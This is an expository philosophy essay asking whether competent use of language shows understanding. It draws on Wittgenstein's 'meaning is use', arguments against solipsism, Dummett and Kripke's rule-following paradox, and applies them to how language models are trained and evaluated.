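# Does Using Language Show Understanding? Meaning as Use, Solipsism and Language Models

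## What is being asked when we ask whether a speaker understands

Talking is the most familiar sign that someone has a mind, and René Descartes thought it a decisive one. He wrote that no machine could arrange its words so as to answer meaningfully whatever people said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Millière and Buckner (2026) quote the remark in *The Philosophy of Language Models* because language models now seem to do this. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and can converse on almost any topic.

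Philosophers and others have drawn two conclusions from the use of language. The first is that solipsism, the view that only my own mind exists or that I cannot know of any other, is wrong. A solipsist has to put this view into words, and some philosophers hold that nobody could have words unless there were other people. The second is that anyone or anything that speaks well must understand what it says. Both conclusions seem to draw support from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use, which may be why people treat them as one. But the arguments for them are separate, and one can fail even if the other succeeds.

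### One answer from three sources

A patient who has just started a blood thinner asks why she should mention it to her dentist. She gets this answer: "These tablets slow down clotting, so a pulled tooth may bleed for longer. Tell the dentist before he starts." The answer could come from a doctor, a recording on the pharmacy's telephone line, or a language model.

The words seem to mean the same thing in all three cases. The patient learns the same fact and can act on it, and she would be foolish to ignore the recording because a machine played it. An expression's semantic content is what it means, whether or not whoever produced it understands it. Bender and Koller, whose position Millière and Buckner set out, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning or produce genuinely meaningful output. Borg holds instead that a language model's words inherit their content from the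 community whose language it is, although the model lacks original intentionality (being about something in its own right, and not merely through a maker or an interpreter). Whether or not Borg is right, one can coherently hold that the words have meaning but the speaker doesn't understand them.

Whether the speaker understands them is therefore a separate question. The recording plainly does not. If the patient says that she had a tooth out this morning and is still bleeding, the recording plays its two sentences again. The doctor drops the general explanation, asks how long it has been going on, and tells her what to press on the wound and when to go to hospital. A current language model will do much the same as the doctor. This distinguishes it from the recording, but whether it understands as the doctor does depends on what understanding is, and people disagree about that. Keller and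 Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a framework by Chen and colleagues that sorts accounts of understanding. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it behaves in the right ways and succeeds at the right tests. On model-based accounts, it also needs suitable internal representations of what it is talking about, so a machine could meet the first standard and fail the second. Others would say that understanding has to be something the speaker experiences. In what follows, "understanding" means a speaker's grasp of what expressions mean, whether that grasp is an ability, an inner state or an experience.

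We may also be asking whether the speaker is conscious. A speaker can be conscious without understanding, as when a patient who knows no English is wide awake, perhaps in pain, and understands nothing of an explanation in English. It is harder to say whether something can understand without being conscious. A doctor in dreamless sleep has not lost her English, so if understanding is an ability, she has it while she experiences nothing. But her case does not show that something that was never conscious could understand. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, thinks that in a limited sense it could. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential kind that people have, and credits current models with a good deal of the functional kind in bounded domains and none of the other.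 Anyone who thinks understanding is an experience will reply that functional understanding is not really understanding.

In conversation, though, people easily move from talking about understanding to talking about consciousness. Millière and Buckner cite a survey in which 67% of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and those who used it more attributed more. They find an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious.

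### Competence and performance

The recording played a perfect answer but could not produce another. Linguists' terms for this gap, competence and performance, go back to Noam Chomsky's work of 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) defines competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance as the constrained way that knowledge shows in actual speech.

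Linguistic competence here covers more than grammar. It means a stable ability to use a language appropriately, as distinct from any single performance. A definition of competence can assume the conclusion by including understanding. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) defines linguistic competence as the ability to use one's knowledge of a language in producing *and understanding* utterances. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023) usefully separate formal competence, the knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns, from functional competence, which they explain as understanding and using language in the world. On either definition, it is trivial that a fully competent speaker understands, so the dispute becomes whether the machine is competent. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) offer more neutral definitions in *Anthropocentric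 bias in language model evaluation*. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Neither definition mentions knowledge or understanding, so one can still ask whether a competent system understands.

Performance can mislead in both directions, since a student can do well without competence by cheating or do badly despite it by panicking. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." Language models reliably gave the expected answer, that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) recount in *Deflating Deflationism* that models still gave this answer when someone rewrote the riddle so that the mother died instead. Their success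 on the original was therefore poor evidence that they had worked anything out. But it would be rash to conclude that they could work nothing out, since people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah.

Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the panicking student's kind of failure with an experiment by Hu and Frank. One way to test a model's grammar is to ask it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Another is to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, because answering a question about grammar takes more than sensitivity to grammar, and some models had trouble with the extra task.

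Unequal test conditions can also mislead. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on verbs whose subjects lie several nested clauses away. Lampinen then pointed out that the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. So no single success or failure settles whether a speaker is competent, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also argues. The evidence has to come from many performances, under conditions varied enough to rule out simpler explanations.

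### Two kinds of solipsism and two inferences

Ontological solipsism holds that only my own mind exists. Sceptical solipsism holds that I cannot know that any other mind exists, even if others do. Both are more than beliefs about how many minds there are. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, Stephen Thornton imagines the sole survivor of a nuclear war, who might correctly believe that no other mind exists. She is not a solipsist, because she knows what it would be for there to be others. The solipsist Thornton describes goes further than either definition. He can make no sense of a pain that is not his, because to him "pain" means "my pain".

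The two kinds of solipsism need different refutations. The existence of other minds is enough to refute the ontological solipsist. To refute the sceptic, I must also be able to *know* the premises from which I conclude that other minds exist. A sound argument would not refute him if it had a premise that nobody could know.

The inference from my own speech to other people runs as follows.

1. I use a language.
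2. Nobody can use a language unless other minds exist or have existed.
3. Therefore other minds exist or have existed.

Thornton defends an argument of this form. He argues that a solipsist needs a language even to think his solipsism, and that a language exists only within a social context. Unlike the solipsist, the survivor has such a context in her past. The argument depends mainly on step 2, which one might call the social premise. This premise has to say that language requires a social context. Pointing out that I learned my words from my parents doesn't help, because the solipsist disputes that there were any parents with minds to learn from.

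The inference from another's speech to understanding has a different shape.

1. This speaker uses a language competently.
2. Whoever uses a language competently understands it.
3. Therefore this speaker understands it.

Step 2 is the sufficiency premise. In a weaker and more popular form, it says that competent use is strong evidence of understanding, and the conclusion becomes that the speaker probably understands. Grzankowski and Keeling's group think it is reasonable by default to attribute a mind to a coherent conversational partner, though further facts may overturn that judgment. Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a warning in the other direction. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the phrase is a caution against inferring understanding from fluent language alone, and readers misunderstand it when they take it to deny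 that models have any learned structure inside. Step 1 also needs support, since we observe only a series of performances.

The arguments also start from different assumptions. We accept that the solipsist understands his own words and ask whether anyone else exists. When we discuss a language model, we take the existence of other people for granted and ask whether the model understands.

Neither premise entails the other. Suppose first that the social premise is true, and language can arise and survive only among several minds. A community of speakers might still build a device from its records that used the language competently but understood nothing. John Searle tried to describe something similar with his Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. If such devices were common, competent use would not even be good evidence of understanding. So the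 social premise can be true while the sufficiency premise is false in both its forms.

Now suppose that competent use is enough for understanding. A creature that had always been alone might still invent marks for the plants on its island, use them when storing food, and correct them when a plant made it ill. If that can count as competent use of a language, the creature understands its marks without any other mind being involved. A philosopher may reply that such marks could never be a language. That reply restates the social premise, which needs a separate argument because it doesn't follow from the sufficiency premise.

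### How a language model produces text

A language model consists of layers of simple units joined by adjustable numbers, its weights. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common scheme, Keller and Eisenmann note, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

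During pretraining, an optimisation procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to raise that token's probability. It repeats this across text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation.

Developers therefore train the model further, first on example conversations and then on human judgements of which answers are better. "Reasoning" models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. All this training changes the weights set in pretraining, so, as Lin stresses, it is not a removable filter over an unchanged model.

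To write a reply, the system computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In many products, surrounding software also lets the model search documents or run programs, and adds the results to the text.

### "It only predicts tokens"

Many people conclude from a description like this that a model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason, let alone understand. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. "Predicting tokens" can refer to two different processes, which *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes. In training, the model is given the true text so far and learns to assign the true next token a high probability. In generation, the model's own output becomes its next input. We can't tell from either process what the network computes to arrive at its probabilities.

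A network predicting the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" is more likely to favour "are" over "is" if it keeps track of "keys" and disregards the nearer noun. In a study that Millière and Buckner cite, Lasri and colleagues erased the information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, and its verbs stopped agreeing properly with their subjects, which showed that the model had been using that information. The training objective rewarded the right verb however the model found it. Similarly, a network that predicts what follows "2 + 2 =" may be adding or remembering, and the objective rewards either method. Keller and Eisenmann compare training to evolution, which in effect rewards survival and reproduction and has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds.

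The slogan is also an incomplete account of the training. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, point out that a thing's function can change when its makers start to optimise it for something new. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water, and they argue that it remains a water displacer however many people oil hinges with it, because nobody has reworked the formula for hinges. Language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice. This is a good argument against saying that models "only" predict the next token. It gives less support to the claim that they understand, because knowing a thing's function doesn't tell us how it performs that function, or how well.

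A sceptic can restate the complaint as a claim about explanation. Once we know how the model was trained, the sceptic says, we don't need to appeal to reasoning or understanding. Grzankowski and colleagues, in their paper on deflationism, reply that this works only if the training explanation competes with the mental one and is the better of the two. Often the two don't compete. A neurophysiologist's account of why someone reached for a glass does not obviously rule out that she did so because she was thirsty. Nor is the training explanation clearly better, since "it was trained to predict tokens" applies equally to every output, brilliant or absurd, and so doesn't help us predict which will come next.

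They do allow one case where a model's training history plausibly counts against a mental explanation. Training data are full of people describing what they feel, so a model trained on them would produce such descriptions whether or not it felt anything. Its reports of experience are therefore weak evidence that it has any. But if a model gets new sums right under varied conditions, then it can add, even though it learned to do so by predicting text. Whether understanding is more like feeling or more like adding depends on whether it is an experience or an ability.

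## What "meaning is use" says about understanding

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, argued that understanding a word is more like being able to do something than like having an experience. Many of the book's numbered remarks are exchanges with an imagined objector, so it is easy to quote on either side of a question. Scholars disagree about whether he had a theory of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, some find positive views about language in the book, while others think he only wanted to free philosophers from their confusions. He wrote that "we may not advance any kind of theory" (§109).

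### Words as names

The slogan "meaning is use" comes from §43 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where the claim is more guarded. He says that for "a large class of cases—though not for all", we can define the meaning of a word as "its use in the language". He does not list the exceptions, but he adds that we sometimes explain what a name means by pointing to its bearer.

Wittgenstein argues against a picture of language that he finds in Augustine's account of how he learned to talk. In this picture every word is a name, and its meaning is the thing it stands for. This fails even for ordinary names. If the meaning of "Mr N. N." were the man himself, it would make no sense to say "Mr N. N. is dead" after he died (§40). The picture fits other words even less well. Wittgenstein imagines sending someone to a shop with a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer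 marked "apples", looks up "red" on a colour chart, and counts to five, taking out an apple of that colour at each number. We can see how he uses "five" without looking for an object that it names.

Wittgenstein does not object to saying that "five" stands for a number if it clears up a misunderstanding, but he thinks it tells us little until we know what people do with number words (§10).

### The builders

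In §2 a builder, A, and his assistant, B, have a language of four words: "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A calls one out and B brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. A written record of every word spoken on the site would show how often A called for slabs and which calls tended to follow which, but nobody could learn from it what "slab" means. For that we would need to see what B fetches, what A does with it, and what happens when B brings a pillar instead. So "use" has to cover what prompts a word, what follows from it and how people correct it, as well as the words around it. Wittgenstein uses "language-game" to mean language together with the actions it is woven into (§7).

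B learned his words partly by watching a teacher point at a stone and say its name. Hearing "slab" may now make him picture one, but that isn't the word's purpose in this language. With different training, the same pointing would have given B a quite different understanding of the word (§6). He might, for example, have learned to keep away from slabs. Whole sentences also depend on their context. "Five slabs" can be an order or a report of what is in a pile, perhaps in the same tone of voice, and the difference is in the role the words play (§21).

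### "Now I can go on"

Whatever comes to mind when a person hears a word, we still have to see what they do with it. The objector can reasonably reply that we often understand a word in an instant, whereas its use extends over time, so what we grasp must be something other than its use (§138), perhaps a picture. In Wittgenstein's example, the word "cube" brings to mind a drawing of a cube, but with a suitable method of projection the same drawing would fit a triangular prism. Adding a picture of the right method doesn't help, because someone could apply that picture in different ways too.

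He then describes a pupil learning to write the numbers (§§143–155). The teacher guides his hand from 0 to 9 and waits for him to go on alone. If he writes digits at random, the lesson may end there. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we are tempted to say that he has understood wrongly. Even if he eventually gets it right, Wittgenstein thinks we cannot state how far he must continue before we can say that he has mastered the system. The objector suggests that the understanding is a state that produces the correct writing. But to identify such a state we would need to know how the pupil's mind or brain is built, apart from what he does (§149), and teachers manage without knowing this. What makes one continuation correct is a further problem, about rules.

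We use "understands" more like "can" than like "is in pain". Someone may have understood a word since yesterday, but it would be odd to say she has understood it continuously, as we might say of pain. Similarly, a chess player still knows the game when she is not moving a piece.

Sudden understanding looks like the best case for an inner event. A writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and B exclaims, "Now I can go on!" He may have hit on the formula

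aₙ = n² + n − 1

or noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may have recognised the series, or simply felt that it was easy. None of these is the understanding. The formula might occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. As for the feeling, Wittgenstein imagines a man on whom light is always dawning, who cries "Now I have it!" and can never carry on (§323). And if nothing had gone through B's mind except the words "Now I know how to go on", but he then wrote 41 and continued correctly, we might well say that he did know.

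The circumstances justify B's exclamation, for instance that he has learned algebra and used such formulas before. Wittgenstein compares the exclamation to a signal, and we judge whether B gave it rightly by what he does next. If B fails to continue, our judgement depends on why. We will say that he did know if someone interrupted him, but if he merely got stuck, we may say that he was wrong, or that he knew and then lost it.

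These examples make a strong case that no particular image or feeling is necessary or sufficient for understanding. They do not show that something with no experience at all could understand, because everyone in them is a conscious human.

### Criteria and the reading-machine

If B's correct continuation is not itself the understanding, the two must be related in some other way. Wittgenstein calls the continuation a criterion of understanding, and he contrasts criteria with symptoms (§354). A falling barometer is a symptom of rain because people found by experience that the two go together. The look and feel of falling drops are a criterion, because we learn what "rain" means partly through them. They can still deceive us, as when a neighbour's hose sprays the window, but what deceives us then is an appearance *of rain*, and Wittgenstein says the fact that it counts as one is "founded on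 a definition". A criterion is evidence because of what a word means, not because of a discovered correlation, and it can mislead. Correct sums are this kind of evidence, since nobody first identified understanding in pupils and then discovered that it tended to go with getting sums right.

Wittgenstein thinks that what counts as understanding varies with the circumstances, whereas a behaviourist definition would equate understanding with certain performances. When his objector asks him to admit a difference between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it, he answers, "What greater difference could there be?" He says he is rejecting a misleading picture of inner processes, not denying that they occur (§§304–308). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some commentators nevertheless take his private language argument to commit him to behaviourism.

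He tests these ideas on a simpler ability, reading aloud, and deliberately leaves out whether the reader understands the text (§§156–171). A practised reader can read a newspaper aloud with his mind elsewhere, as "a mere reading-machine". A beginner spells out some words and guesses others, and his teacher says that he isn't really reading. Yet the same thing may go through both their minds as they say a given word. Reading doesn't depend on having a particular sensation either. A man who has memorised a Russian sentence and pretends to read it will certainly feel that he is cheating. But suppose that a drug makes a fluent reader feel that he is reciting from memory. If he correctly reads out a page he has never seen, it would be perverse to say that he isn't reading.

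Wittgenstein also considers the mechanism behind reading. He imagines a trainer teaching people, or other creatures, to serve as reading-machines. One pupil gets an early word right by accident and later gets long runs of words right. Wittgenstein says it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first unless we lay down an answer, such as the first word of the first fifty he gets right in a row. We could say that an actual machine that turns marks into sounds, as a player piano does, began to read once someone had connected certain wires. But when we say that the trained pupil is reading, we mean only that he reacts to written signs in certain ways, whatever the mechanism.

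The objector protests that we know too little about the brain. Wittgenstein replies that we are assuming the brain must contain a "reading connexion" without having found one. This reply is less effective now that researchers can look inside some systems, as Lasri and colleagues did with a language model. But they knew they had found the model's information about singular and plural partly because it got verbs wrong when they removed that information. Someone searching a brain for the reading connection would likewise need to know first which pupils could read.

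### Living beings and machines

People who think a machine could understand can find support in these remarks. The trained pupil's reading does not depend on any particular mechanism. When Wittgenstein asks whether a machine could think, he replies that the human body comes as close as possible to being such a machine (§359). In §281 he says that we can ascribe sensation, sight and consciousness only to "a living human being and what resembles (behaves like) a living human being", and in §360 he says much the same about thinking. If behaviour is the test of understanding, a machine that behaves like us should count as understanding.

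Their opponents can point to the word "living". Wittgenstein contrasts a stone, to which it seems absurd to ascribe pain, with a wriggling fly, which cannot talk but where pain "seems able to get a foothold" (§284). He says that we don't credit a parrot or a gramophone with talking to itself (§344), and that he had to bring in God to imagine a parrot with understanding (§346). He calls it a secondary use of the word "pain" when we speak of dolls as being in pain (§282). He also denies that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement, and some readers take this to suggest that no experiment could overturn it.

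Neither side can settle the matter by quoting Wittgenstein. A language model writes very much like a human being but is unlike one in most other ways, and Wittgenstein doesn't say how much likeness is enough, or what kind. His remarks in §281 and §360 also aren't about understanding words, since §281 concerns sensation and consciousness and §360 concerns thinking. He warns that the use of a word is clear only in normal cases, and that we become less sure what to say as cases grow more abnormal (§142). A language model that can discuss slabs for hours but has never lifted one is an abnormal case. Whether it takes enough part in human life for our usual words to apply is a separate question.

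### Three theses

People quote "meaning is use" in support of three different claims.

- **Use fixes meaning.** An expression means what it does because of how people use it.
- **Use is the evidence for understanding.** We tell whether a speaker understands an expression by how she uses it.
- **Understanding consists in the ability to use.** To understand an expression is to be able to use it correctly, and nothing more.

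The claim that use fixes meaning is about expressions, while the other claims are about speakers. The pharmacy's recording about blood thinners means something because English speakers use those words as they do, though the recording understands none of them. So we can't tell from this claim alone whether a given speaker understands. Someone who thinks that understanding is an experience can also accept that use is evidence of it, as groaning is evidence of pain. But treating use as evidence supports only the weaker form of the sufficiency premise, on which competent use makes understanding probable. The full premise requires the claim that understanding consists in the ability to use words. Even then we have to say which ability we mean, since B showed his grasp of "slab" by fetching slabs rather than by talking.

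The claim that use fixes meaning also faces a difficulty that Heck, in *Use and Meaning*, takes from John McDowell. If we may mention meaning when we describe use, we can say that people use "Snow is white" to say that snow is white, which is true but explains nothing. If we may not, we seem to be left with the noises people make and the circumstances in which they make them, and few philosophers now believe that meaning reduces to those. McDowell concludes that there is no deep question here. Heck agrees that we hear one another as saying things, not as making noises, but disagrees with McDowell's conclusion, because we can still ask what gives the words their meaning. The answer must not assume the meaning we want to explain, so Heck wants a description of use between the two extremes, but admits that we have no very good idea what the full answer would look like.

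### Dummett's demand

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, adopted the idea that understanding a word means being able to use it correctly, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* explains. He added that a speaker must be able to show all of her understanding in her use of the language, since people could not communicate any part that stayed hidden.

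He turned this demand against the view that to understand a sentence is to know what would make it true. Mathematicians can understand Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, without having a proof, a counterexample or any method sure to produce one. On the view Dummett opposes, they know what it would be for the conjecture to hold of all the infinitely many even numbers, whether or not anyone could ever prove it. The difficulty is how they could show that they know this. *Manifestation and Compositionality* explains that if we could never recognise the circumstances that make a sentence true, we have no occasion to use it correctly or incorrectly, and so no occasion to show that we grasp it.

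Dummett's alternative is that they understand the conjecture because they could recognise a proof of it if they saw one, an ability they can demonstrate. On this view, we can no longer assume that every statement is either true or false, since there may be no proof either way. Vignolo (2010), in *Meaning, Classical Logic and Semantic Realism*, argues that we can avoid this consequence, because we can accept that meaning is use without explaining truth in terms of what we can find out. *Understanding, proofs, and compositionality* raises another problem for Dummett's view, which is that a theory that builds the meanings of sentences out of their parts may not always give speakers enough knowledge to recognise the proofs.

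McDowell presses the main objection, that ordinary practice already manifests understanding. The mathematicians test the conjecture on new numbers, work out what would follow from it, and refuse to assert it without a proof. If we may say that they are wondering whether every even number is the sum of two primes, their practice shows their understanding. If we may report only sounds and circumstances, no finite stretch of behaviour will show all of anyone's understanding, even of "add two". So the demand seems either easy to meet or impossible. Dummett needs a description of use between these two, which is what Heck is looking for. Dummett himself went beyond sounds and circumstances, holding that speakers have implicit knowledge of their language, which *Dummett's Notion of Implicit Knowledge* describes as neither purely theoretical nor purely practical.

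If Dummett is right, when two speakers would use a language the same way in all circumstances, either both understand it or neither does. A machine that matched us completely would then understand language as we do. But it would have to match us in what we do with words as well as in what we say.

### Hard cases

"Die" and "pass away" seem to mean the same, but a doctor will write "died" in the notes and say "passed away" to the widow. If every difference in use were a difference in meaning, there would be hardly any synonyms. Wittgenstein gives a partial answer when he says that "Now I can go on" and "Now the formula has occurred to me" can have the same sense in particular circumstances, because they achieve the same thing there, even though they don't have the same sense in general (§183). So two words may be synonyms for one purpose and not for another. Those who want a stricter notion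 of synonymy can say that only part of a word's use fixes its meaning, for instance the part that bears on whether "he died" is true. But they must then pick out that part without relying on what the word means, so they face McDowell's dilemma again.

Imagine a wedding guest who has learned a Hungarian toast by heart. She recites it perfectly at the right moment, and everyone drinks. The toast has its usual meaning, and she has used it correctly. But she couldn't adapt it for a christening, or answer if the bride's father asked what she meant by the second line. An ability account correctly implies that she doesn't understand the Hungarian, although she knows what the toast is for. It is less helpful for deciding where rote learning ends and understanding begins. Wittgenstein points out that an unbroken series of cases connects reciting from memory with spelling out every word (§161). The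 guest could learn ten more phrases, then a thousand, then how to swap one name for another, and there may be no particular day when she begins to understand.

Finally, someone may understand without being able to speak. The ability account can allow for this if he can still act, since the builder's assistant never says a word. Total paralysis is a harder case. Suppose a man lies motionless for months after a stroke, then recovers and repeats what his visitors said about him. Nobody would conclude that he began to understand them only when he recovered. A defender of the ability account can say that he kept the ability but lost the means to use it, like a pianist with her hands tied. A critic will ask what that ability was during those months, if not an inner state. I may not know how to answer that from behaviour alone, but the man's earlier life at least gives us reason to credit him with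 the ability. Wittgenstein did not know what to conclude from the memories of Ballard, a deaf man who recalled wondering how the world came into being before he had learned any written language (§342). Unlike the paralysed man, Ballard had no earlier years of conversation as evidence that he understood.

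## What makes a use of a word correct: rules and the private diary

If understanding a word is the ability to use it correctly, something must make some uses correct and others incorrect. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke imagines a sceptic who argues that nothing about a speaker does this. Kripke drew the argument from Wittgenstein, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, he presented it only "as it struck Kripke" and thought Wittgenstein might well disapprove of his wording.

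### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has done many sums in her life, but never with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her that she should have said 5. He suggests that by "plus" and "+" she has always meant a function he calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

The two functions give the same results for numbers below 57, so every sum Jones has ever done fits both. The answer that accords with her past use is 125 if she meant plus and 5 if she meant quus. If she meant quus, she has just departed from her own usage without noticing.

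The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what makes it the case that Jones's word "plus" stood for addition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, he allows her perfect access to everything she has ever done or had in mind, and challenges her to find there the fact that she meant plus. Kripke admits that the suggestion that she meant quus is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false. And if no fact settled what Jones meant yesterday, none settles what she means now, since tomorrow the sceptic can ask the same question about today. The same problem arises for words outside arithmetic. Everything Jones has called "green" would also fit a word that applies to green things until the year 2100 and to blue things after that.

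Jones may protest that she learned a rule, not a list of answers. To add two numbers, she counts out one heap of marbles, counts out another, pushes them together and counts the lot. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which is the same as counting except when one of the original heaps has 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. He can reinterpret any further rule she gives for "count" in the same way. A mental picture would not help her, for the reason Wittgenstein gave about the picture of a cube, and she could not work out from a special feeling of meaning "plus" what to say about 68 and 57.

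### What Jones would have said

A more promising reply appeals to what Jones was disposed to do, not just what she did. A glass that never breaks is still fragile, because it would break if someone dropped it. Similarly, Jones would have said 125 yesterday if anyone had asked her, and one might say that for her to mean plus was to have this disposition.

This rules out quus as Kripke first defined it, but Jones's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished hearing them, so she has no disposition to add them. The sceptic therefore defines a new function, which matches plus for every number Jones could handle and gives 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit both functions. We might say that she would give the sum if she had a bigger brain and a longer life. Kripke answers that we have no idea what someone with a brain full of extra matter would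 do, and that she might go mad. If we stipulate that she would carry out her intention to *add*, we have assumed what we set out to explain.

People are also disposed to make mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry, so she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that she means plus and got it wrong. But if she means whatever function her answers follow, then 28 is the right answer and she never makes a mistake.

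Kripke's main complaint was that a disposition concerns what Jones *will* answer, whereas what she means bears on what she *should* answer. This is the most disputed part of his case. Critics such as Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that meaning creates obligations. If "green" means green, calling a ripe tomato green is incorrect, but on their view that alone doesn't imply that anyone ought not to do it. Paul Horwich thinks a disposition can have consequences for what we should do, given a general principle, such as that we should believe the truth. Even if they are right, the first two problems remain, because any account of meaning has to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

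Simon Blackburn answers the problem about large numbers by comparing Jones to a glass on Earth, which is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri too, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, he says, the right answer for an enormous sum is the one Jones would reach by repeating procedures she is already disposed to use. This is appealing because someone who adds in columns needs only the sums of single digits and a habit of carrying, however long the numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, so the sceptic can ask which procedure she is using. Paul Boghossian adds that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine Jones finishing these sums we may have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she might also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but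 we would not conclude from this that she has the potential to be world champion.

The problem about errors seems harder, because it arises even for small numbers. Jared Warren proposes that we count only Jones's stable dispositions in normal conditions, when she is not drunk or exhausted. That would let us discount an occasional slip. But if Jones gives the sum in normal conditions, she might mean plus and be right, or mean a function like quus and be wrong. To exclude the second case, we seem to need to know already what she means.

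### Could a machine settle it?

Kripke argues that the sceptic's problem applies to machines as well as to Jones, even though a machine's program seems to fix what it does. A program on paper is one more set of signs that the sceptic can reinterpret, and an actual machine is finite and sometimes breaks down. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the resulting circle. Suppose a pocket calculator displays 5 for 68 + 57. It has malfunctioned if it is an adding machine, but it is working correctly if it is a quadding machine. We can't tell which of its outputs are malfunctions until we know which function it computes, and we can't know that until we know which outputs to disregard. Asking the engineer what she designed it to do doesn't help, because the sceptic can then ask what she meant by "add".

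Wittgenstein explained why machines seem to solve this problem (§§193–194). We often use a machine, or a drawing of one, to represent a movement, and we forget that real parts can bend, break off or melt. The movement then seems to be in the machine already, like an object in a drawer. This seemingly fixed movement belongs to the machine as a symbol, and we are the ones who use it as a symbol.

Kripke's problem therefore gives no more reason to doubt machines than to doubt people. Someone who says that a computer cannot really add, because nothing in it determines plus rather than quus, has to explain what in Jones's brain does determine it. Researchers testing whether a language model has learned a rule can check only finitely many cases, and the same is true of a teacher testing a pupil.

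### The sceptical solution

Kripke rejects the conclusion that nobody means anything as "insane and intolerable". It would also defeat itself, since the words that state it would mean nothing. He distinguishes two ways of avoiding it. We could find the fact that the sceptic asked for, which he calls a straight solution. Or we could accept that there is no such fact and argue that we never needed one, which he calls a sceptical solution and attributes to Wittgenstein.

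This solution asks when people are entitled to say "Jones means plus" and why it is useful to say it, instead of asking what would make it true. They are entitled to say it when Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough, and when her mistakes are recognisable, such as forgetting to carry, and not bizarre, such as answering 5. It is useful because we need to know whom we can deal with. If I ask a grocer for five apples, I rely on him to count as I do. Kripke takes it as a fact about us that nearly everyone goes on in the same way after similar training, and he offers no further explanation of why we agree.

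A person considered in isolation has nobody to agree or disagree with. According to Kripke, we could then never say that he should have answered 125 when he was inclined to answer 5. On this account, a language that only one person could understand is impossible, because we can say that someone means something only by reference to a community.

The community may be no better off than Jones. Blackburn points out that everyone's dispositions together are still finite, so they also fit both plus and the sceptic's second function. And if an answer isn't right just because it seems right to Jones, it is unclear why it should be right just because it seems right to all of us. Boghossian and others object that even if "Jones means plus" does some job other than stating a fact, there must still be correct and incorrect ways of using that sentence, and the sceptic can ask what determines which are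 which. Olivia Sultanescu and Claudine Verheggen, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, complain that Kripke's solution "sheds little light" on how there can be correct and incorrect uses at all. These objections make it doubtful that agreement can *constitute* correctness, but it can still be good evidence of what someone means, as it plainly is when a teacher marks sums.

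### "There is a misunderstanding here"

Many of Kripke's critics think that Wittgenstein never accepted the paradox. In §201 he sets out the paradox that a rule could never determine what to do, because we can interpret it so that any action fits. But in the next paragraph he says that there is a misunderstanding here, since we have been giving one interpretation after another, as if each satisfied us until we thought of the next. He concludes that we can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it in actual cases.

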